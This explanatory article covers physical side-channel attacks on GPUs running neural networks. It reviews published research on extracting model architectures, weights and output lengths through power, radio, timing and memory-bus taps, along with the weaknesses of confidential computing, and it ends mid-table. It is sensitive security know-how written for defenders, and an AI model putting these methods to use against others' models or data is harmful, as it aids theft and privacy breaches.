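# Physical side-channel attacks on GPUs, and defences that cost GPU capacity

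## What leaks from a GPU, and how close an attacker must be

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that carries out thousands of simple calculations at the same time. GPUs do much of the arithmetic behind neural networks, including language models. A GPU's current, temperature, electromagnetic field and running time change with the program it runs and, much more faintly, with the numbers the program processes. A side channel is a way to learn secrets from such physical or timing behaviour instead of from a computer's intended outputs.

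Side-channel attacks developed in cryptography, where the secret is a short key. A neural network can hold millions or billions of secret numbers, and the amount that leaks can vary between parts of the network (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025, *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*). In early work on GPUs, Maia, Xiao and colleagues used the hardware's magnetic field to work out a network's structure (*Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*).

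An attacker may want three things from a running model, according to Horváth, Lauret and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of physical attacks on neural networks: its inputs, its architecture and its weights. A network passes numbers through a series of layers, and in the simplest kind of layer each output is a weighted sum:

output = x₁·w₁ + x₂·w₂ + x₃·w₃ + b

The x's are the inputs, such as the pixels of an image or the numbers that stand for the words of a prompt. The w's are the weights and b is an offset, all learned in training. Whoever copies all the learned numbers has, for practical purposes, stolen the model. The architecture is the number, types and sizes of the layers, without the weights. An attacker who has only the architecture must still train his own look-alike model, but he can then search it for inputs that fool the original. He also needs the architecture to recover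 the weights, because every weight attack in the survey either recovers the architecture first or assumes that the attacker knows it.

The survey lists 27 attacks, only six of which target GPUs. Five recover architecture, one recovers weights, and none recovers inputs. Most of the early evidence on weights and inputs comes from simpler processors and from FPGAs, chips whose circuits the user can reconfigure.

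### How a GPU spreads a matrix multiplication

A layer computes many weighted sums, which together form one matrix multiplication, in which a grid of inputs times a grid of weights gives a grid of outputs. No output depends on any other, so a GPU can compute them in parallel. Software cuts the output grid into tiles, and the GPU assigns the tiles to its streaming multiprocessors (SMs), the identical blocks that do its arithmetic. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU, has 132 SMs. Each SM runs the work as threads, each a single sequence of calculations, in groups of 32 called warps. The threads in a warp carry out the same instruction on different numbers. Recent Nvidia GPUs also have Tensor Cores, circuits inside each SM that multiply two small matrices in one instruction.

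In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) examined one such calculation on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer with eight working SMs. (The lead author also worked on the *SoK* survey.) The first layer of their test network ran as 512 threads, or 16 warps, with four warps on each of four SMs. Each of those four SMs used all the layer's weights, but with different inputs.

Running hundreds of calculations at once both hinders and helps an attacker. Their signals overlap, which makes any single calculation hard to isolate, but the same weight is also used in many places at the same moment. One Tensor Core instruction in this layer multiplied each weight by 16 different inputs, and in theory a probe above a single SM could capture every weight in the layer. Horvath and colleagues expect that larger models would force an attacker to probe more SMs.

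### Why the signal depends on the numbers

A GPU stores a number as a row of binary digits, each held by a small circuit at a high or low voltage. To change a digit, the chip must charge or discharge the transistors and wires attached to it, which takes a pulse of current. A digit that stays the same takes far less. Changing a register (a storage slot next to the arithmetic circuits) from 0000 to 1111 flips four digits, while changing it from 0000 to 0001 flips only one.

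The Hamming distance is the number of bits that differ between the old value and the new one. If the old value was zero, this equals the number of ones in the new value, which is its Hamming weight. Both counts only approximate power use, because they leave out everything else on the chip, but attackers have used both to extract model weights from several kinds of hardware.

The pulse of current adds to what the GPU draws from its power supply, so a sensor on the supply line can detect it. It also produces a changing magnetic field, which a coil or an antenna can detect without touching a wire. The statistical analysis is the same for both measurements, so an attacker who can analyse one can usually analyse the other.

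The time an operation takes, by contrast, depends on its type and size and on what else is using the same circuits, and a software timer can often measure it.

### A correlation attack on one weight

In a correlation attack, the attacker records a physical signal many times while the GPU performs calculations. Each recording of one calculation is called a trace. The attacker then makes guesses at a secret number, predicts the signal each guess would cause, and keeps the guess whose prediction best matches the traces.

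Suppose a GPU multiplies the known inputs 1, 3, 5 and 7 by one secret weight, a whole number from 1 to 7. If the weight is 3, the products are 3, 9, 15 and 21, or 11, 1001, 1111 and 10101 in binary, which contain 2, 2, 4 and 3 ones. If the weight is 5, the products are 5, 15, 25 and 35, which contain 2, 4, 3 and 3 ones in binary. The attacker records a trace for each input and reads 2.3, 1.9, 3.8 and 3.1 in arbitrary units. These readings are close to the counts for 3 and a poor match for those for 5, so 3 is the better guess.

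Attackers measure how closely two series match with Pearson's correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and is near 1 when the series rise and fall together. The coefficient does not depend on scale or offset, so the attacker need not know how many microvolts correspond to a flipped digit or how much steady current the rest of the chip draws.

| Guessed weight | Predicted number of ones | Correlation with the measurement |
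|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 or 4 | 1, 2, 2, 3 | 0.39 |
| 3 or 6 | 2, 2, 4, 3 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 2, 4, 3, 3 | −0.19 |
| 7 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | None, as the prediction never varies |

In the toy case, a weight of 6 fits exactly as well as 3, because doubling a number moves its binary digits one place to the left and adds a zero, so the count of ones stays the same. A real GPU usually lets the attacker tell the two apart, because it adds each product to a running sum and overwrites the old sum with the new one. If the old sum was 1, the overwrite flips 2, 3, 2 and 4 digits for a weight of 3, and 2, 2, 4 and 3 for a weight of 6.

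Real measurements are also far noisier than this one, because the attacker's target register accounts for only a tiny part of the chip's activity. The right guess may stand out only after many thousands of traces with varying inputs.

The method remains practical because the attacker can guess one weight at a time. An 8-bit weight has 256 possible values, so the 288 weights in the layer that Horvath and colleagues attacked take about 74,000 guesses in total. Guessing them all together would take up to 256²⁸⁸ guesses. If a register only ever holds the sum of several products, the attacker would normally have to guess their weights together. Four 8-bit weights have about 4.3 billion possible combinations, and Horvath and colleagues avoided that search by setting the inputs multiplied by three of the four weights to zero.

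That detail means their attacker could choose the model's inputs. This matters to a defender because a correlation attack on weights requires the attacker to at least know the inputs, since he can't predict a signal without them. A paying customer of the model easily meets this condition, but a passer-by with an antenna may not. An attacker who already knows the weights can use the same method to guess at the inputs.

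### Near field and far field

Close to a source, in the near field, a small probe can read fine detail because it picks up mainly the circuit beneath it. An attacker can move the probe across the chip to find the best spot. These local fields fade quickly with distance. *Peering Inside the Black-Box* (Xiao, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier attacks on a GPU's magnetic signal needed a sensor within millimetres of the power line. Farther out, in the far field, an antenna receives waves that the source has radiated. These waves carry much farther, but the signals from all the circuits arrive mixed together with other radio signals.

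A well-known formula puts the boundary between the two at

R = 2D²/λ

where D is the largest dimension of the source and λ is the wavelength. Horvath and colleagues applied it to an Nvidia RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. They took the chip, 2.5 cm across, as the source, and its clock frequency of 2,565 MHz gives a wavelength of about 12 cm. The boundary then lies about 1 cm from the chip. They concede, though, that something other than the chip may do the radiating, and because D enters as a square, this makes a great difference. If a 30 cm length of circuit board were the source, the same formula would give 1.5 m, which is farther than the 25 cm and 100 cm at which they placed their antenna. Nobody should use the formula to mark out a safe distance on a server-room floor.

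Signals get out this far because parts of the GPU emit radio waves. The memory clock, the core clock and the voltage regulators each produce a fairly steady wave, and the chip's activity changes that wave's strength, much as music changes the strength of an AM station's carrier wave. An off-the-shelf software radio can remove the carrier and keep the variations, so an attacker can follow a clock of several gigahertz without recording billions of samples a second.

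The source of the signal an attacker records affects what they can learn. Horvath and colleagues found that a GPU's memory emits a much stronger signal than its core clock. The memory signal follows memory traffic, which outlines the layers of a network but doesn't show the arithmetic involving each weight. The core clock signal is more closely related to that arithmetic. Using 300,000 traces of it, they could tell statistically whether a single weight in Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, was fixed or varied at random. This is evidence that the weight affects the radiation, but reading the weight's value is much harder.

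### Five levels of access

Mohammadi and colleagues divide attackers into physical and remote. Five levels are more useful to someone who has to guard a building, because "physical" covers both an antenna in the corridor and a probe on bare silicon.

A remote attacker has an account or a program on the machine and never comes near it. *Energon* (Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of attacker. A nearby attacker is in the same room or on the other side of a wall. Xiao and colleagues tested this case with their system, ModelSpy, using a radio carried in a backpack.

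At the next level, the attacker opens the server's case and puts a sensor on a cable or an interposer on a connector. An interposer is a device inserted between two components to read what passes between them. The TEE.fail attack places one on the wires between a server's main processor and its memory modules. Intel (2025) describes the interposer as passive and places physical attacks of this type outside the scope of its protections.

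At the chip surface, the attacker removes any cooling and holds a probe over the silicon, as in *BarraCUDA* (2023) and later *Kraken*. The last level of access is a chip laboratory or factory, where attackers can cut into the package, aim lasers at the circuits or tamper with a chip before its owner receives it.

| Access level | Equipment | Time on site | Example | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
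| Remote | User account on a shared GPU | None; each trace takes two minutes of readings | Energon, by Chaudhuri and colleagues | Architecture, from a list of known models |
| Nearby | Antenna and software radio in a 20-litre backpack, up to 6 m away | 0.12 seconds per capture on average | ModelSpy, by Xiao and colleagues | Architecture, layer by layer |
| Inside the case | Interposer on the memory bus | At least the time to open the server and fit the device | TEE.fail, which Intel describes | Attestation keys, with which a processor signs statements about what it is and runs |
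| Chip surface | Small magnetic probe, amplifier, fast oscilloscope | Not reported; roughly 100,000 to 300,000 traces | Kraken, by Horvath and colleagues | All 288 weights of one layer |
| Chip laboratory or factory | Package-opening tools and lasers, or a place in production | The chip is in the attacker's hands | Laser faults that hold part of a sum constant, an idea of Horvath and colleagues | Nothing: they did not try it |

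The results in the table come from very different machines, so they should not be read as what each attack would require on other GPUs. The chip-surface attack worked on a small board with exposed silicon, and the 288 weights belong to a toy network. ModelSpy targeted consumer graphics cards. TEE.fail extracted keys from CPUs, not GPUs, but GPU confidential computing (hardware isolation and encryption meant to keep data secret from whoever runs the machine) also relies on such CPUs. None of the five examples recovered the text of a prompt.

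Much of the difference between the rows comes from how often each sensor takes a sample. At a clock rate of 1 GHz, each of Energon's seven readings a second covers about 140 million clock cycles. Xiao and colleagues reduced their radio signal to 10,000 samples a second, or one every 100,000 cycles, which is enough to clearly show a layer that runs for a few milliseconds. The oscilloscope in the *Kraken* experiments took about 22 samples per cycle. The attacks that have recovered weights so far have relied on fast sampling close to the chip, which is expensive and conspicuous.

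### Power and timing leaks that need no physical access

Chaudhuri and colleagues used no probe for their attack, which relies on power and heat. Nvidia builds power and temperature sensors into its cards, and a standard utility, nvidia-smi, lets any user read them without administrator rights. The team collected the readings about seven times a second.

Even these coarse readings showed different power patterns for different models. On a laptop GPU, a small translation model drew about 6 W while it processed the input sentence. As it generated the translation word by word, its power draw rose in steps to 20 W, because each new word lengthened the text it had to process. An older type of network, built for images, drew a steady 27.5 W or so.

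The team then recorded 100 two-minute traces for each model on an A40, a data-centre card, and trained a classifier on them. It sorted eight public language models into four families with an average accuracy of 89%. Within one family, Google's T5, it identified the number of attention heads (parallel units inside a layer) correctly every time. However, the four T5 models in the test, which have 8, 12, 16 and 32 heads, also differ in overall size, so a classifier based only on the higher power draw of bigger models would have scored just as well.

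Chaudhuri and colleagues considered an attack on a cloud customer who rents one slice of a GPU while the attacker rents another. Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature gives each customer separate SMs and memory, but the power and temperature sensors cover the whole card. The scenario is plausible, but their measurements do not quite establish it, because Nvidia does not offer MIG on the A40 they tested. They ran other programs alongside the victim instead. Nvidia responded that operators should turn telemetry off for sensitive uses, such as MIG and confidential computing.

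A second way in is the queue for the GPU. Without MIG, programs that share a GPU normally take turns, and each has the chip to itself for a slice of at most about 2 milliseconds. Kim, Lim and colleagues, in *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH*, wrote a program that runs an empty loop for slightly longer than one slice. The GPU has to break off the loop, let the victim have its turn and then come back, so the total time for the loop includes the length of the victim's turn. Thousands of such measurements form a pattern. From it a classifier picked out which of 20 image-recognition networks the victim was training, with an average F1 score of 94.40% on three consumer cards. (The F1 score drops both when a classifier raises false alarms and when it misses cases.)

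The attacker in this experiment had ordinary user rights and did not read any sensor. The attack's success depended partly on chance, though, because the score fell as low as 50.16% when the number of other programs on the GPU kept changing.

*Behind Bars*, by Gu, Levine and colleagues, reports a leak between MIG partitions on the H100, although MIG should prevent such leaks because its customers do not take turns on the GPU. The leak comes from memory barriers, commands that make the GPU finish earlier memory operations before starting later ones. A barrier in one customer's partition slightly slows a certain type of memory access in the others. Programs send work to a GPU in units called kernels, and every kernel launch triggers a barrier. A single answer from GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small language model, involves about 19,000 launches. A customer in another partition can follow the rhythm of these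 launches by timing their own memory accesses.

Gu and colleagues used the rhythm to identify which of 20 language models was running, with an F1 score of 94.28%. For answers of 30 to 100 tokens, with one request running at a time, they could also work out the length of GPT-Neo's answers to the exact token (about three quarters of a word) in 97.4% of cases. If the model handles several requests together, an observer sees a set of lengths but cannot match them to particular prompts. The newer H200 behaved like the H100. On the older A100 and A30, launching a kernel sets off no barrier, and the attack on language models fails. How MIG behaves with confidential computing switched on was still unknown when they wrote, because Nvidia had not released the driver for that combination.

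All three attacks recover facts about a model, such as its family, its name or the length of its output, but no weights or prompt text. The loss may be small for a company that runs a publicly known model, but it is larger for one that hides which model it uses or whose customers want to keep private what kind of task they submit.

### Three questions for sorting an attack

A defender can quickly work out what access a power attack requires from where the sensor is. The label "power attack" covers both attacks that call for better physical security and attacks that call for changes to system administration. An antenna in a corridor, a coil on a cable and a probe on the silicon each call for different precautions. Energon uses a sensor that the manufacturer built into the card.

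Software on the machine can supply the readings Energon uses, so removing users' access to the sensors helps against it, while guards and shielded rooms do not. Software cannot supply what a probe on the chip measures, because telemetry at seven readings a second has far less detail than an oscilloscope trace. Switching off telemetry therefore does not stop an attacker with a probe.

Xiao and colleagues trained ModelSpy largely on recordings of memory traffic from Nvidia's profiler, a tool for measuring how programs use the GPU. This works because the traffic rises and falls with the GPU's radio signal. An attacker who could run the profiler on the victim's machine would get much the same information without going near it. The profiler normally needs special privileges, as Gu and colleagues note, and operators of sensitive systems disable it. Disabling it blocks this software attack, but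 an attacker can still pick up the radio signal through a wall.

The attacker may also need to practise first on an identical device. Horváth and colleagues, in their survey, treat such a device as standard equipment. The three remote attacks also needed classifiers trained on the candidate models. Each classifier chooses among the 8, 16 or about 20 models in its training set, so it cannot correctly identify a private architecture outside that set. ModelSpy is less limited. Xiao and colleagues tested it on 260 architectures that were not in its training data, though it did best when the attacker knew which GPU the victim had. A correlation attack can work without a training set because its predictions are calculated, but the attacker still has to find out which instructions the GPU executes and where on the chip their signal can be measured.

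How much protection this requirement gives depends on the hardware. Anyone can buy a consumer graphics card and study it in private for months. A data-centre GPU costs far more, and an accelerator that its maker keeps for its own data centres may be impossible to buy. The requirement gives almost no protection against remote attacks, since anyone who can rent time on the victim's type of GPU can also practise on it.

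## Signals from the power cable and from across a room

A GPU's memory clock radiates a wave whose strength rises and falls as the GPU reads and writes memory. Xiao and colleagues describe the result as a product:

received signal = clock wave × memory activity

*CLAIRVOYANCE* (Liang, Zhan and colleagues, 2022) measured this wave on an Nvidia RTX 2080, a consumer graphics card. The card's memory transfers data at 13,600 MHz, and the wave appears at an eighth of that rate, 1,700 MHz. A layer that runs for one millisecond spans 1.7 million cycles, so the wave's strength alone gives a rough graph of memory traffic over time.

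The layers show up in this graph because the GPU normally finishes one before it starts the next, and memory traffic drops during the short wait between them. The layers also look different from each other. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across an image. Its trace starts with tall spikes, as the GPU fetches data, and ends with a gap. A fully connected layer, in which every input affects every output, leaves a much more even trace.

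The length of each segment gives clues to a layer's hyperparameters (settings such as the number and size of its filters). On the same input, layers with 32, 64 and 128 filters lasted 14,192, 27,479 and 52,760 samples on average, so doubling the number of filters almost doubled the time. But a layer with 64 small filters can take as long as one with 256 larger filters that move across the image in bigger steps, and an attacker then needs several recordings to tell them apart.

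Graphics cards already use spread-spectrum clocking, which varies the clock's frequency slightly and helps the card meet limits on radio interference. This spreads the clock's energy over a wider band, weakening the wave at any single frequency, but it gives little protection against eavesdroppers. The variation repeats, so Liang and colleagues could learn its pattern and undo it. Xiao and colleagues picked up the same activity anywhere between 5 and 6 GHz, even though their cards' memory clocks lay above their radio's range.

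Memory traffic does not reveal the weights, because the GPU moves the same number of bytes whether a weight is 0.3 or 0.7.

### A three-dollar sensor on the cable

Different operations draw different amounts of current, so the current in a GPU's power cable also reveals information about what the GPU is running. In 2022 Maia and colleagues measured the cable's magnetic field with a $3 sensor placed within a few millimetres of it. The sensor took 47,000 readings a second, enough to detect all but the shortest steps of a neural network.

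Researchers trained a classifier on 500 networks to label every reading with the operation the GPU was performing at that moment. On an Nvidia Titan V, it labelled 96.8% of readings correctly. For 40 of 64 test networks, the recovered sequence of steps matched the original exactly. Most errors were on rare or brief steps. Only 37% of the readings labelled as average pooling, a step that shrinks an image by averaging neighbouring values, were labelled correctly.

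The team then estimated the hyperparameters of each layer separately and used a solver to make the layers fit together. This works because each layer's output must have the size that the next layer expects. In an ordinary convolutional layer, that size follows from the other settings:

output width = (input width + 2 × padding − filter width) / stride + 1, rounded down

Padding is the border added to each side of the image, and stride is the distance the filter moves at each step. An image 224 pixels wide, with a filter 3 pixels wide and 1 pixel of padding, gives an output width of 224 at stride 1 and 112 at stride 2. If the attacker estimates a stride of 2 and an output width of 118, the solver can correct the width to 112. Even before such corrections, the estimates for convolutional layers were right 96% to 97% of the time.

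The attacker in this experiment had to know the size of the inputs but not their content. The GPU also had to process a large enough batch, typically 64 to 96 images, to produce a clear signal. Results were best when the training data included the same type of card as the victim's. When Maia and colleagues left the victim's card out of the training data, accuracy ranged from 61.3% on an old GTX 960 to 93.9% on a GTX 1080, for which the training data included two similar cards.

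Someone has to open the computer to place this sensor, but its short range helps the attacker pick out one GPU among several. Maia and colleagues found no interference in workstations with several GPUs when the power cables were more than 7 mm apart. Many data-centre GPUs are modules that draw power through a circuit board rather than their own cable, so an attacker would have to place the sensor elsewhere.

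### From two metres to six

Liang and colleagues took their measurements without opening the computer. They claim a range of "several meters", but the measurements they report come from 2 m away, with and without a 16 cm drywall partition in between. They identified the layers of two image networks by eye and found the shortest layers hard to tell apart. Very small images left no readable pattern. They call the results preliminary.

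ModelSpy, which Xiao and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, went well beyond both earlier experiments. They tested it on five consumer cards, the RTX 3060, 3060 Ti, 3070, 4060 and 4060 Ti. The 2,820 architectures in their tests had between 2 and 152 layers and included image networks, recurrent networks and transformers, the type used in language models.

The experiment covered 141,000 inference trials, in which a GPU ran a trained network. In 115,000 of them, the attackers recorded memory traffic inside their own machines. Scripts could collect and label these records automatically, so practice data took little effort to gather. The other 26,000 trials were recorded by radio, half for training and half for testing.

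On the test recordings, ModelSpy was 97.6% accurate at segmenting layers and 94.0% accurate at identifying hyperparameters. Xiao and colleagues also retrained the method of Maia and colleagues on the same radio signals, and its segmentation accuracy was 87.1%. ModelSpy reached 92.5% without the memory-traffic data. About half of its improvement in segmentation therefore came from a better way of reading noisy signals, and the other half from the extra training on memory-traffic data.

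The 97.6% figure is the share of time steps labelled correctly, so layers that run longer count for more. It does not mean that ModelSpy recovered 97.6% of layers or of whole networks. A stricter measure is the number of layers that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to correct the recovered sequence, divided by the length of the true sequence. ModelSpy averaged 0.14, or about 14 corrections for every 100 layers, and scored 0.20 on ResNet-101, a deep image network with many branching connections.

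These errors may matter little to an attacker who wants a look-alike model to practise on. Xiao and colleagues used the recovered architectures to train look-alikes of five image classifiers, and made slightly altered images that fooled the look-alikes. On one standard image set, an average of 54% of these images also fooled the original classifiers. The rate was 56% when the look-alikes used the exact architectures, and 31% when they used a mixture of well-known architectures.

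They also trained four recovered networks from scratch, and each performed within 1% of the original. This is weaker evidence that the architectures were right, because quite different networks can score about the same on an easy task.

### Walls, Wi-Fi and unfamiliar cards

Xiao and colleagues obtained their main results with an antenna 1 m from the computer. They also tested harder conditions, using the RTX 3060 Ti and 100 unfamiliar architectures for each.

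| Condition | Layer segmentation | Hyperparameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m, nothing in between | 97.1% | 88.4% |
| Glass wall | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| Wooden wall | 96.0% | 87.7% |
| Concrete wall | 96.1% | 85.7% |
| Busy Wi-Fi access point 2 m from the victim | 96.6% | 85.5% |
| Busy Wi-Fi access point 1 m from the victim | 88.4% | 80.7% |
| Antenna 5 m away | About 87% | 81.7% |
| Antenna 7 m away | 42.3% | Not reported |

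An ordinary wall and normal Wi-Fi traffic give almost no protection. Distance helps much more, but the 6 m limit is not a safety margin because it applies to a particular antenna. In a preliminary test, a dish antenna worked from more than 10 m away.

ModelSpy was less accurate on unfamiliar software and hardware. After training only on networks that ran in PyTorch, a common software library, it labelled 66.9% of time steps correctly when the victim used TensorFlow, a rival library. Training on both libraries raised this to 95.0%. When it was trained and tested on different cards of the same generation, average accuracy was 91.6% for one generation and 85.5% for the other, but it fell to 70.5% when the cards came from different generations. A defender can't rely on an unusual software set-up for long, because an attacker who learns of it can add it to the training data.

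The evidence on language models is thinner. ModelSpy did well on variants of BERT, an early and fairly small language model, with about 9 corrections per 100 entries. Xiao and colleagues also show a visible pattern in recordings of Llama, Meta's family of language models, but they don't report ModelSpy's accuracy on Llama. They tested only single GPUs, leaving models spread over several GPUs to future work.

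### A weight read through glass

Horvath and colleagues tried to read the weights of Llama 3.2 1B on an RTX 4090, using an antenna 100 cm from the chip and behind a sheet of glass. They tuned their radio to the GPU's core clock, whose signal follows the arithmetic more closely.

The researchers recorded each of 4,000 different inputs 500 times, for a total of 2 million traces. Averaging 500 recordings of the same input reduces random noise by a factor of about 22, the square root of 500. At an illustrative rate of 50 recordings a second, the whole set would take about 11 hours.

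Horvath and colleagues analysed a signal that depended on the sum of eight products, and so on eight weights at once. They assumed that the attacker already knew seven of these weights and had to find only the eighth, which by their count had 5,106 possible values. They ranked the candidates with a correlation attack, giving rank 0 to the best match.

The attack targeted one weight in each of three matrices in the model's first layer. The right value ranked first among the candidates in the first matrix, fifth in the second and twelfth in the third, so the attack identified one weight and narrowed the other two to short lists. Blind guessing would place the right value in the top 12 only about once in 425 attempts, so the results are good evidence that weights leak over this distance.

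A real attacker would have no right answer to compare against, so they could not tell that the fifth or twelfth candidate was the correct one. They would also have to find the seven neighbouring weights first, which makes the search far larger. Llama 3.2 1B has more than a billion weights. Horvath and colleagues say their attack has limited practical use, and they expect metal shielding to stop it.

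They do point out that an attacker may not need to steal every weight. Many developers adapt a public model with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The attacker can download the public model and would have to steal only the additional weights. Even for a model of this size, however, there can be hundreds of thousands of them.

The length of an answer was far easier to recover. A language model runs through all its layers once for each token it generates, and each run is visible in the radio recordings. Horvath and colleagues could count from one to five tokens in a batch of 32 requests. Larger batches made each run longer, though not in proportion to their size. An eavesdropper may therefore learn how long an answer is and roughly how busy the GPU is without recovering any weights.

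### In a hall of thousands of GPUs

All these radio experiments used one consumer card. In a data centre, an antenna would receive signals from many GPUs at once, often of the same type and with clocks in the same range.

A rough calculation shows how hard it would be to single out one card. The width of an antenna's beam, in radians, is about the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna. ModelSpy's panel antenna was 20 cm wide and worked at 5 GHz, where the wavelength is 6 cm, so its beam was about 0.3 radians wide, or 1.8 m across at a distance of 6 m. A server rack is about 60 cm wide, so the beam would cover three racks side by side. Narrowing the beam to 10 cm at that distance, about the space of one card, would take an antenna, or a row of antennas, 3.6 m wide.

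Large models are also harder to attack because they run on several GPUs. If each GPU handles different layers, its signal shows only part of the architecture. Xiao and colleagues suggest separating the signals with several antennas but have not tried it. Metal in servers and racks would also weaken the signals by an amount that depends on the installation.

Mixed batches, in which a GPU processes requests from many customers together, do less to protect the model's architecture, because the GPU still runs the same layers in the same order for every batch. The length of each layer's signal changes with the number and size of the requests, which makes the hyperparameters harder to estimate. But a busy server runs the same model all day, so an attacker has many chances to record its signals.

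Unrelated programs on the same GPU disturb the signal more. When Maia and colleagues ran other work in the background of their power-cable experiment, their classifier's accuracy fell below 50% once that work took up roughly 45% to 50% of the GPU. They had trained the classifier only on clean signals, though, and an attacker who trained on noisy ones might do better.

Batches that mix requests from different customers make an attack on weights much harder. In their leakage tests, Horvath and colleagues filled the whole batch with copies of one input, so the same signal appeared 32 or 128 times at once. If an attacker supplies only one of 32 requests and knows nothing about the others, the part of the signal they can predict is 32 times weaker. The number of traces needed grows with the square of that factor, so the attacker would need about 1,000 times as many. If the 2 million traces in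 the Llama experiment also came from full batches of copies, the attacker would need about 2 billion. The other customers' data would also add noise.

We found no published measurement of radio signals from GPUs in a working data centre, although one may exist. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) reports measurements taken through the power supply of an Nvidia H200 NVL, a data-centre GPU. Amodo Design, which offers GPUs fitted with sensors for security research, provided the hardware. The paper's dataset has 930 genuine and 680 adversarial five-second recordings, covering 17 open models and 25 kinds of non-AI work.

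*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) also relies on current measurements from an H200 NVL, which it uses to check whether a GPU is doing the work its operator has declared. One dataset it cites contains training runs hidden inside work declared as serving, which means answering users' requests. These measurements need a sensor on the card's own supply, so they don't show how much an antenna would pick up across a hall.

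### The building's power meter

A meter on a building's electricity supply is much farther from the GPUs and much slower than a sensor on one card. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) examines whether an outside inspector could use such a meter to detect training. It treats the total power as the sum of a steady overhead and the power that the AI work draws:

total power = fixed overhead + AI power

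Training repeats the same cycle many thousands of times. In each cycle the GPUs calculate and then exchange their results, and their power rises and falls. If a cycle takes two seconds, the frequency spectrum of the total power shows a sharp line at 0.5 Hz. Serving users' requests produces no such line in the study's model. The line remains visible when training and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) make up only part of the total load.

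The meter in the study's standard case takes a reading every 50 milliseconds. Many layers last only a few milliseconds, so dozens can pass between readings. A meter this slow may reveal to a competitor that a company has begun a training run, but it can't follow the sequence of layers the way ModelSpy does.

The standard case is also favourable. It assumes a peak AI power of 850 W, about as much as one large accelerator draws, and random meter noise of only 4 W. It also assumes that the power signal reaches the meter unchanged. In a real building, the current first passes through power supplies, distribution equipment and sometimes batteries, all of which can smooth out the rhythm.

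## Taps on the memory bus and the limits of confidential computing

An interposer, a device placed on the wires between two chips, can copy the data itself, whereas an attacker with an antenna or a current sensor has to work out the secret from by-products of a calculation. Weights and prompts travel along such wires on their way to a GPU, so someone with physical access to the inside of an ordinary server could read them. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by encrypting the data before they reach the wires. Since 2025, however, several teams have defeated it with interposers that cost $1,000 or less.

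Confidential computing comes from cloud computing. A cloud customer usually rents a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others. The hypervisor, the program that runs the virtual machines, can normally read everything in their memory. In a confidential virtual machine, the server's main processor (CPU) encrypts the memory with a key that the hypervisor never receives. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. Nvidia extended this protection to GPUs in 2023, starting with its Hopper generation, according to *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024).

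### What Nvidia encrypts and what it leaves in the clear

In *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, Verma and Drean (2026) describe what the encryption covers. They work for Tinfoil, which sells access to AI models running in confidential mode.

| Place | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell (B200, B300) |
|---|---|---|
| CPU memory | Encrypted | Encrypted |
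| PCIe, the link between CPU and GPU | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| NVLink, the link between GPUs | In the clear | Encrypted |
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the GPU chip | In the clear | In the clear |
| The GPU's computing units | In the clear | In the clear |

A model's weights stay in HBM while it runs. The GPU controls which programs may read HBM, but it stores the weights there unencrypted, as *CloakLM* (2026) explains. It does so because it rereads the weights on every pass through the model, and encrypting each access would slow it down too much.

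*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) says instead that Blackwell's B100 has encrypted HBM. It appeared before any cloud company offered the B100 in confidential mode, so nobody could yet rent one to check. The two accounts from 2026 agree with each other and are more likely to be right.

It is less clear whether Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation, encrypts data stored in HBM. StorageReview describes a Rubin rack in which every bus is "encrypted in transit", which covers the links between chips but not necessarily the data once they reach HBM. Buyers who care about this should ask Nvidia for a written answer.

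Leaving HBM unencrypted makes sense only if the chip package keeps attackers out. HBM is in the same package as the GPU, so an attacker would need a chip laboratory to read it, rather than a device plugged into a socket.

The encryption also does nothing about the signals in the earlier sections, because the GPU still does the same work on plain numbers.

### Why the GPU depends on the CPU

A GPU carries out commands that a CPU sends it. In confidential mode, the GPU can't read the CPU's encrypted memory, so the virtual machine encrypts each command or piece of data and puts a copy in a shared area called the bounce buffer. The GPU reads the copy from there and decrypts it. Results return the same way. The virtual machine and the GPU both hold the keys, so anyone who can read the virtual machine's memory can get the keys and decrypt the traffic between them, even if the GPU's copy of the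 keys is secure.

The owner of a model therefore wants proof about both chips before handing anything over, which attestation is supposed to provide. The CPU signs a statement, called a quote, about the software that the virtual machine started with. The GPU signs a report on its identity and firmware, using a private key that Nvidia fuses into the chip during manufacture.

In one arrangement that Intel documents, Intel's service checks the CPU's quote and passes the GPU's report to Nvidia for checking. If both pass, the owner can release the key that decrypts the model. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes the key going into the confidential virtual machine, on the CPU's side. An attacker who can fake the CPU's quote can therefore have the key delivered to a machine with no protection.

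Outsiders can check only part of this system. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) pieced together how it works from scattered documents and experiments on Nvidia's kernel module, the only component with public source code. The paper could give only reasoned guesses about some of the other components.

### Same value, same address, same ciphertext

The weakness that the cheapest eavesdropping attacks exploit lies in how server CPUs encrypt their memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes the method, which combines a secret key with the physical address of the data:

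ciphertext = Encrypt(key, address, value)

This formula has no input that changes with every write, so if a program writes the same value to the same address twice, the same ciphertext crosses the memory bus twice. Cryptographers call this deterministic encryption.

Suppose a program keeps one digit of a secret at a time in a fixed place in memory, and that the digit is either 0 or 1. The attacker has read the program's code and knows that it always clears the place to 0 before it starts. A tap on the wires records the following:

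| Step | Ciphertext on the wires | What the attacker concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Program clears the place | 7CE1 | 7CE1 stands for 0 |
| First secret digit | 3A90 | Different, so it must be 1 |
| Second secret digit | 7CE1 | 0 |
| Third secret digit | 3A90 | 1 |
| Fourth secret digit | 3A90 | 1 |

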